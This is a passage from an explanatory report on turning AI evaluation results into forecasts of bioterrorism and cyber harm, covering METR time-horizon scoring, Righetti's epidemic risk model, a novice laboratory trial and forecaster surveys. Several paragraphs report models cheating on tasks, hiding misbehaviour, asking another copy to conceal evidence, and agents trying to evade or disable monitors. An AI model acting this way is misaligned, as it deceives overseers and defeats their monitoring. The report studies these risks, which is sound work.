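| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 7.9 | 7.4% | 1.3 | 1.3% |
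| As success | over 270 hours | over 54 | over 35% | no interval to work from | |

A forecaster who takes the scores at face value could put the chance of harm anywhere from about half of 1% to more than a third. Most of that range disappears after allowing for error in the scores. A harmless system could easily have scored 71 hours, because the interval around that figure covers almost ten doublings. The calculation crudely treats this lopsided interval as a bell curve, but no reasonable treatment would restore a ratio of 8.

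For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the horizon estimate more than twentyfold, which is a bigger problem than ordinary sampling error. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even with that nearly fivefold range, METR could still call the model an on-trend, low-risk improvement.

How to count cheating depends partly on the harm being forecast. A laboratory that wants AI to automate its research gains nothing from a faked solution, so a forecast about automated research should count cheating as failure. Finding hidden files and exploiting a flawed test environment are close to the skills that matter in a forecast of cyber harm. Even then, 270 hours is too high, because a task that takes a person days to do honestly may take far less time to cheat at.

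METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. In effect, METR gave the horizon result a likelihood ratio close to 1 and returned to its prior.

The cheating is better evidence about propensity. METR reports that the model also concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the conduct and so would probably notice something worse. It could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That follows from the conservation of expected evidence.

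### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

Suppose the capability score is reliable. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, is the fullest public attempt to convert such a score into a chance of catastrophe. It estimates the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years and is deliberately started by one person or a group of up to five, acting on nobody's orders. That event is much more severe than the one SB 53 describes. The estimate leaves out attacks by states or larger groups, and weapons that don't spread from person to person.

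Righetti multiplies five quantities to get an annual probability:

- **Number of people.** About 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment. Another 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million have neither.
- **Share able.** This is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered. Experts disagree about it by orders of magnitude.
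- **Share not stopped.** Some people with the skill would still fail outside a laboratory exercise, or the police would catch them.
- **Share who try.** For comparison, Righetti uses past attempts to obtain biological weapons, at about 0.01 per million people a year, and publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents, at about 0.1 per million.
- **Share of attacks that spread.** Righetti puts this at 20%, with a range from 10% to 40%.

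Multiplying by a sixth quantity, the deaths if an attack does spread, gives expected deaths per year. Natural epidemics suggest about 2.5 million.

The AI scenario assumes two test results. In a controlled trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a difficult virus task by ten percentage points. In a separate study, AI helps people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti then changes the shares as follows, before accounting for any safeguards.

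| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share not stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year (product) | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The expected number of attacks is 0.0079 a year without AI and 0.056 with it. A fifth of attacks spread, so the yearly chance of one that spreads is about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulation gives 0.15% and 1.05%. In the simulation, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold with AI, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups less likely to try. People with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the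 risk before AI, and science graduates account for about 60% of it afterwards.

Much of the increase comes from assumptions rather than the trial result. Changing only the number the trial measures, the share of science graduates who are able, raises the risk from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that an AI strong enough to raise that share would help the other two groups, which brings the risk to 0.68%, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed, which brings it to 1.1%. Both assumptions are reasonable, but nobody has tested them. Righetti leaves the share not stopped unchanged, reasoning that AI would help with planning but the newly able people would be less exceptional, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

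The effects also multiply. When Righetti raises only the science graduates' success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When only their willingness to try is raised to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both brings the figure above 100,000.

The summary tables mislabel one row. They describe the share not stopped as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", whereas the main text defines it as the share who succeed. Taken literally, the label would make the AI figure 2.7%. The summary also prints 67% and 33% where the main text has 65% and 26%, and those values give 0.17% and 1.4%. At one point the text says that Righetti raised the figure for novices to 50%, which would give about 0.2% and 2%. The risk rises several-fold under every variant, but the choice of variant changes the final figure by more than many test results would.

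### Why the median is too low a forecast

Righetti's simulation draws each quantity at random from a range of plausible values, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figure is the median result. It differs from the product of the printed values because the ranges have a long tail of high values and because some of the printed values are closer to means than to medians. The clearest example is the number of deaths, which ranges from 100,000 to 10 million. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1 million, well below the printed value of 2.5 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, whereas the simulated median is about 2,000.

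The mean matters more than the median for a harm forecast. Someone who thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should forecast 1%, because the event would happen at that rate on average across the two cases. Righetti's 90% intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. If the results follow a lognormal curve, the usual shape for a product of uncertain quantities, the means are about 0.35% and 2.6%. A forecaster who accepts Righetti's ranges should use more than double the headline figures.

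Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in the spring of 2025 and gave their own estimates.

| Median annual chance of a lone-attacker epidemic | Without AI | With AI, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably moved their estimates towards his. They also disagreed more than the medians show, since some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap.

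To apply the model to a specific system, a forecaster has to account for what the scenario leaves out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system would pass both tests, and that its safeguards prevent nine in ten of the people who would misuse its help from getting it. The scenario adds 0.9 percentage points, so the system adds about 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.027 points. A test result that raises the 30% to 60% doubles this to 0.054 points. A forecast of harm that would not have happened without the system should include only this added risk, because the 0.15% was there already.

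Harm can also become much more severe without becoming much more likely. In a further scenario, AI helps find a more dangerous virus as well. The annual chance rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. A forecast that covers only the chance of reaching 10,000 deaths would barely change.

### Asking experts about one step of an attack

Righetti starts from a trial that measures what people can do with AI. Most test results are benchmark scores, which are less direct evidence about harm, so somebody has to judge what they imply. In the Cybench study, Murray, Papadatos and others at SaferAI, a research organisation, tried a way of collecting such judgements.

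In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware and then steals data or money. The scenario has six components: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, the chances of success at three successive steps, and the damage from a completed attack. The pilot covers only one step, making and installing the malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success without AI.

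The researchers chose five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose it was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The researchers averaged the answers without pressing the experts to agree.

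The estimate rose from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else changes, the risk from the whole attack rises in the same proportion, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the older models and 1.6 to 2.6 for the stronger one. The estimate for the stronger model is now the relevant one, since the top Cybench score had reached 82% by the end of 2025.

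These numbers are weak evidence. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the questions. Fifteen minutes is little time to judge how a competition puzzle relates to a criminal operation. The estimates also assume that attackers can use the model's full abilities, by defeating its safeguards or obtaining its weights, so a forecaster has to multiply the estimates by the chance that attackers get this access.

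Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach in December to whole attacks. They proceed in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success.
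3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose the evidence to be used, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change, given a particular score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation like Righetti's.

The researchers want a reusable way to convert scores into estimates of damage, so that they can apply it to a new model's result without another round of interviews. They hope to claim, for instance, that if a model scores above a given level, they are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. Because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant harm, the researchers also try using language models as estimators, after comparing them with human experts.

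Estimating all the quantities together matters because AI can increase damage without making any single step more likely to succeed. It may let the same group attempt ten times as many attacks, or enable attacks by people who otherwise could not carry them out. In SaferAI's cyber models, the main cause of the increase in damage differed by type of attack. A benchmark of difficult tasks is a poor guide to harm that grows mainly because attacks require fewer resources.

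### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the chances of several steps is safe only if each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume their quantities are independent, usually without justification. Checking this is laborious because the number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five quantities to 45 with ten.

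Multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack can understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has two steps, and a fifth of attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each step 80% of the time and unskilled ones 10%, so the average success rate is 24% at each step. Treating the steps as independent gives a 5.8% chance (24% × 24%) of completing both. The true figure is 13.6%, because most attackers who get through the first step are skilled and will probably get through the second.

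If AI raises the unskilled attackers' success rate to 40% at each step, the forecaster who assumes independence would calculate a rise from 5.8% to 23%, a factor of four. The true rise is from 13.6% to 25.6%, less than a factor of two. Assuming independence leads the forecaster to underestimate the original risk and overestimate the effect of AI. Righetti partly avoids this mistake by treating three groups of people separately and by trying to estimate what share of those with the laboratory skill are not stopped.

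Bayesian networks represent such dependence directly, in a diagram. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its inputs. In the example, an arrow would run from the attacker's skill to each of the two steps. Given evidence about one node, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the rest, including those that influence it. An attacker who has completed the first step is more likely to be skilled, which raises the chance of success at the second.

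Jackson and some co-authors had earlier proposed such a network for deciding when AI-enabled cyber risk crosses a threshold that should trigger a pause or an audit. The network also includes defences as nodes, so a user can examine what would happen if those defences improved. Jackson and colleagues write that SaferAI's scenario models give more operational detail about particular attacks, while the network focuses on how causes interact across a whole system.

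In a Bayesian network, the probability table for each node grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A node with ten yes-or-no inputs needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers who adapt to a new defence and defenders who then respond.

For most forecasts about a specific system, a short chain of steps with separate estimates for skilled and unskilled attackers captures the main dependence between the steps and takes much less effort than a full network. A full network is worth building when one test result affects the estimates for several steps, or when one safeguard protects several steps. Teams that use different structures will have trouble comparing their answers, and the field has not agreed on which structure suits which risk.

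### Can anyone check these models?

The main objection to all this work is that almost nobody has validated it. The probabilities come from experts' judgement, often about events that have never happened, and a simulation can't add information that the experts lacked. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the December methodology that data on harm directly linked to AI are too scarce for proper tests. They note that the absence of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper limit on the estimated rate of such attacks.

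That limit is very loose, because thirty years without an event rule out only annual rates above about 10% at the usual 95% level. Waiting also will not settle whether AI has raised the risk from 0.15% to 1.05% a year. Each quiet year is slightly more probable at the lower rate, but a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of that rate would take about 250 quiet years. A single attack would be stronger evidence than a single quiet year, with a ratio of 7 in favour of the higher rate, but the forecast would have been needed before the attack.

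Cybercrime happens often enough that forecasts of it can be checked sooner. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and recorded losses don't change, researchers can find out why. Even so, Jackson and colleagues report serious difficulties. Estimates of losses vary widely between sources, and the portals that track software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, attacks carried out without it will also become harder to find, and without those attacks as a baseline, nobody can measure the increase due to AI. The remaining option may be experiments in which some participants use AI and others don't.

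Some researchers respond by giving less precise estimates. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that sorts likelihoods into bands spanning orders of magnitude. These bands reflect the uncertainty, but a test result that triples a risk may leave it in the same band.

A better defence of the numerical models is that they show which quantity a test result can change. Righetti's ranges below are for science graduates before AI, except the last two, which apply to every group.

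| Quantity | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 to 40 million | 4 | Education and wealth statistics |
| Share able | 0.1% to 4% | 40 | Laboratory trials, with and without AI |
| Share not stopped | 10% to 70% | 7 | Exercises that test real defences |
| Share who try, per million a year | 0.003 to 0.3 | 100 | Perhaps intelligence agencies' records |
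| Share of attacks that spread | 10% to 40% | 4 | Research on viruses |
| Deaths if it spreads | 0.1 to 10 million | 100 | The history of epidemics |

A capability evaluation is by far the best evidence of whether the share of people able to start an epidemic has risen from, say, 1% to 11%. But no test of an AI model can measure how many people want to start one, which is one of the two most uncertain quantities in the forecast. That uncertainty alone would leave the annual probability of a deliberate epidemic uncertain by a factor of about 100, even if the evaluation were perfect.

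For the same reason, a forecaster can trust the ratio between the two scenarios' probabilities more than either probability alone. If Righetti's estimate of the share of attacks that spread is off by a factor of three, both probabilities are off by the same factor, and the sevenfold increase doesn't change. The reviewers' medians imply a sixfold increase for the whole group and a threefold increase for the experts alone. A forecaster with a different starting probability can multiply it by three to seven for a system that clearly passes both tests and has no safeguards, and by less if any of that is in doubt.

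Researchers can also check individual quantities long before anyone could check the final probability. When Righetti wrote, he knew of no public study of how well non-experts perform this kind of laboratory work. Active Site, a research group, has since run a trial with novices. It provides direct evidence about the share of people able to do the work, but very little about the share who would try.

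## How forecasters changed biological risk estimates after new test results

In two surveys, forecasters said how a test of AI in biology would change their estimates of epidemic risk, and the results of both tests are now known. In the first, experts said how much their forecasts would rise if AI did well on a virology test. In the second, a different group predicted the result of the Active Site trial and revised their forecasts after seeing it.

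### A forecast tied to a virology test

The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting failed virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%. Biosecurity researchers care about troubleshooting because people usually learn it in the lab rather than from textbooks. If a model can provide that knowledge, an amateur may need less training.

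The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a virology test by early 2026. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

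Raising the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% implies a likelihood ratio of about 5, which is large for one benchmark. The experts also thought that safeguards could cancel most of the increase. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The second would require DNA-synthesis companies in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

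Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Someone who agreed with the median expert's conditional forecasts should therefore have raised their own forecast to 1.5%, or to about 0.4% if both protections were in place.

The protections are only partly in place. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to be about as capable as frontier models, and their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. Screening of synthetic DNA orders has made more progress. Homeland Security News Wire lists a report in Science that the United States has imposed new rules on these orders, but the experts' 0.4% estimate was based on the assumption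 that all major economies would have such rules.

### What the laboratory trial found

The virology test measures what a model knows, while Active Site's trial measured whether people with almost no training could use that knowledge to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 novices worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials.

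The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had registered this measure in advance, and the people who scored the samples did not know which group each came from.

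The trial had only nine successes, so a wide range of effects remains possible. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A secondary analysis is more favourable to AI. The researchers fitted a model that pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, adding accurate pipetting and RNA measurement to the other three. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture (69% against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The best single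 estimate for a forecaster to use is 1.42, because it draws on far more data than nine successes. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that low completion rates had made the main one uninformative, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis with the same interval.

The nine successes are enough for a rough likelihood ratio. If AI made no difference, each success would be about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine came from the AI group would be 24%. If AI had multiplied the success rate by 2.25, about 70% of successes should have come from that group, and the chance of exactly four would be 8%. The result is therefore about three times as probable if AI had no effect as if it more than doubled the success rate, and more than 30 times as probable as if it raised the rate fivefold. The trial is good evidence that the models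 of mid-2025 did not greatly increase what novices could do, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

The trial is also relevant to a bioterrorism model by Righetti, who co-authored the trial. In the model's AI scenario, the share of STEM undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points. The trial's data are compatible with a rise of up to about seven points.

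The models' scores had suggested a larger effect. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI did help novices on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI still scored only 28% on the virology test, well below the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored by themselves.

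Participants in the laboratory had similar trouble. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture tasks than those who used it less.

### Who predicted the result

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI.

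| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI | With AI ÷ internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, although the ranking stayed the same in more than three-quarters of simulated resamples.

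The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but they came closer than the superforecasters on how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33 (last column), compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 1.42 in the trial's pooled estimate. With 17 people, this may be luck. Still, forecasters who want to know how much AI adds shouldn't dismiss the virologists for misjudging how hard the tasks are for beginners.

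The median prediction for the AI group was wrong by far more than chance could explain. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have succeeded, and the probability of four or fewer successes would have been below one in a million. The evidence against the predicted ratio is much weaker, since the trial favours no effect over a factor of 2.25 by only about three to one. Both quantities matter for a harm forecast because the success rate helps determine how many people could attempt an attack, and the ratio helps determine how much of the risk to attribute to AI.

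### How far the result moved them

The same forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Both attacks and laboratory accidents counted. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

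A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. The trial may not explain the whole fall, because participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then. Seeing those forecasts may be why nine people raised their own after a result that by itself gave little reason to, and it probably helped narrow the range of answers.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. A repeat in which only 5% of the AI group succeeded gave a median risk of 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median was 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it was 1.3%. These three answers lie almost exactly on a straight line:

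annual risk ≈ 0.19% + 0.022% × (percentage of novices who succeed with AI)

At a success rate of 5%, the second term contributes 0.11 percentage points, or a little over a third of the total. The forecasters apparently treated most of the risk as independent of what novices can do with AI, which is reasonable because trained scientists, states and laboratory accidents could all cause such an outbreak. A fivefold uplift only about doubles the forecast because it multiplies a little over a third of the risk by five and leaves the rest unchanged, which raises the total by a factor of about 2.5.

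The forecasters' original risk estimate was also hard to reconcile with their predictions of the trial's result. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.8% on the line. But the median risk forecast at the time was 0.3%, the same as forecasters gave for a future trial in which only 5% succeed. Someone who had started at 0.8% and applied the line to the real result would have cut their forecast to 0.3%, a fall of about 60%, but the actual fall was only a third.

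The median answers to different questions can be inconsistent even if each forecaster's own answers are consistent, and rounding matters when the numbers are this small. The forecasters could also reasonably give less weight to a trial of 2025 models when forecasting an event in 2028, but that doesn't explain the original 0.3%. If they expected novices to do so well with mid-2025 models, they should have expected them to do at least as well with 2028 models.

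After the results, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. At 7%, the line gives a risk of about 0.34%, so by the forecasters' own estimates, 0.3% is a better forecast now than it was before the trial.

### Why the later group also started at 0.3%

The experts tied to the virology test had said their forecasts would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top team, which it did in April 2025. The forecasters who predicted the trial answered after August 2025, when this result was already known, but their median forecast was still 0.3%.

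The two surveys had different participants, so we can't say that any particular expert failed to follow through. The mix of people may have lowered the later median a little, since superforecasters made up 39% of the later group and the earlier study's headline figure covers only experts. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than experts did. But the superforecasters in the virology-test study had results similar to the experts', so the mix of people can't account for much of the fivefold gap.

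Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Answers in the later group varied widely, so its median is uncertain, but the 95% interval of very roughly 0.05% to 0.5% still excludes 1.5%.

The change in the event's definition makes the gap harder to explain. The later survey counted any outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage, even if it killed fewer than 100,000 people. More outbreaks would qualify, so the later forecast should, if anything, have been higher.

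The later group may also have assumed stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025, but the 0.4% forecast applied only if model weights were closed, and a motivated person can remove an open-weight model's safeguards within hours of downloading it. Safeguards could therefore justify at most part of the difference.

Comparing the two groups' conditional forecasts is more revealing.

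| What forecasters were told to suppose | Experts in the virology-test study | Forecasters in the trial study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 0.3% before the trial, 0.2% after |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% | Already true |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza virus with AI | 1.25% | |
| Half of novices complete the trial's core tasks with AI | | 1.3% |

The two groups gave nearly the same answer when the question was about what people could do in a laboratory. Most of the later group thought success in the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to make influenza virus, so the last two rows are fairly comparable. The groups differed mainly in how they treated the virology test.

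The earlier experts' answers suggest that they gave the test too much weight. Their median risk estimate was higher if AI passed a written test (1.5%) than if half of all non-experts could make the virus (1.25%), although the second condition is much closer to the harm. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the test result should have raised the estimate clearly less, because a model can pass the test without enabling many people to make the virus, as the trial later confirmed.

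Many people would therefore probably not have moved their forecasts to 1.5% when the condition came true, and they would probably have been right not to. A hypothetical question draws attention to one development and invites a large response. The same development seems less important when it arrives among many others and daily life goes on as before. The later group's forecasts fit this account, since their median was 0.3% both when they expected a success rate of 27% and when they were asked to suppose a rate of 5%.

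Leaving the forecast unchanged is harder to defend. Before the trial's results came out, the virology result was still some evidence that AI could help amateurs, and no public evidence was strong enough to cancel a likelihood ratio of 5. A year without an epidemic would be very weak counterevidence. A forecaster who no longer believed the original ratio should have said so and chosen a smaller one, such as 2, which would have raised the forecast to 0.6%.

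Forecasters can guard against this problem by building the overall forecast from the conditional ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the next trial will find a 25% success rate with AI, and a 90% chance that it will find 5%. With the later group's conditional forecasts of 0.7% and 0.3% for those results, the overall forecast should be 0.1 × 0.7% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.34%. When the result arrives, the forecaster already has the new forecast and needs a reason to use a different one.

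### What a null result from 2025 says about current models

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and newer evidence supports that warning.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA-assembly task, whose first step is choosing materials, which a computer can do from the sequences. Many participants who had been counted as requesting the right materials had in fact requested several options and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 such requests in the AI group, one per person, and only 12 of those people completed the task, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.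 Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

Models in 2025 often gave wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also found that newer models handle poorly written prompts better, which is important for novices.

By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the AI group's overall success rate to about 10%. If all 60 people in the group who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the assembly task instead of 12. The doubling assumes that the same proportion of them would have gone on to complete the other core tasks. On the forecasters' line, it raises the annual risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to about 0.4%. This estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly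 may also have been better at laboratory work. But it also assumes that newer models give no better help with the other tasks, which could make it too low.

The old result is still some evidence about current models. Suppose a forecaster had thought it 50% likely that the 2025 models at least doubled novices' success. A trial result with a likelihood ratio of 3 against this lowers the figure to 25%. Suppose also that current models certainly have this effect if the 2025 models did, and have a 40% chance of having it if they didn't. The probability for current models then falls from 70% to 55%. The trial cuts the odds by a factor of three for the 2025 models, but by only about two for current ones. As models improve further, the drop in probability for the newest models will approach zero.

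There are also reasons to doubt that better models will quickly become much more useful for lab work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere. A novice who can't tell whether cells look healthy may not know what to ask, even if the model could give a good answer.

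The trial was also easier than a real attack in several ways. Its organisers supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some tasks and let participants work on them separately. The virus was simpler to make than influenza. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, and could get more practice with AI than participants got in their four-hour training course.

No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have published results by early November 2026. The closest new evidence comes from tests of the models without human users. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published that month, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't measure whether a novice would succeed with either model's help. A high score on these tasks should change an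 epidemic forecast only slightly, because the virology test predicted the 2025 trial's results poorly.

Active Site plans to repeat the trial reported in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as models change. A repeat of the same size could easily detect a fivefold uplift but would probably miss a doubling. If about 7% of people succeed without AI, the researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as before, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Unless the trial is larger or uses tasks that more novices can finish, another null result would not rule out that AI had doubled the number of novices able to do this work.

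## Test results that only the developer holds

Independent researchers ran and reported the Active Site trial, but evidence about a specific system usually comes from its developer, who designs the tests, runs them, chooses which results to report and writes the summary. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place inside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, despite calls for independent assessment. A forecaster who reads a system card therefore has to estimate both what the tests would have found and what the developer would have published if the model were dangerous.

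### What the developer knows

A developer can directly measure what its model is able to do by testing a version that has no training to refuse dangerous requests. An outsider who sees the public model decline a request can't tell whether it could have answered. The developer can also compare the two versions to see how much of the public model's safety depends on its safeguards.

The developer also has production logs, which record real conversations and the actions AI agents take for customers. These show how often people attempt misuse and how often they succeed. OpenAI has used past conversations to predict how unreleased models would behave, a method the next section examines.

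A developer usually builds many versions of a model before release. It knows which of them failed a test, what the fault was and what changed before the next attempt. Its staff may also use a model for months before the public can, and problems occur during that use. In October 2026, according to Business Standard, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, some of which involved AI agents trying to evade or disable the monitors. Outsiders know only what the company chooses to disclose about such incidents.

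Some of this knowledge is hard to publish even when the developer is willing. In the exchange about Claude 4 described earlier, a system card co-author said that the team had learned a lot from improvised prompts and small one-off tests, but that large standard tests were much easier to document. System cards therefore contain more of the evidence that fits in a table than of the evidence that shaped the developer's opinion. The co-author suggested that neutral experts might one day read the tens of thousands of pages of internal examples and say whether they agreed with the conclusions.

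### What reaches outsiders

Forecasters learn about private evidence mainly from system cards and risk reports. In a risk report, a developer makes its overall case about how dangerous its models are. Outside evaluators sometimes see more, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

Laws now require some disclosure, but most of them send the more sensitive material to a government office that keeps it confidential.

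| Rules | Start | What the public gets | What only the authorities get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Duties under the AI Act from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, but only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full frameworks, a report on each model, serious incidents |
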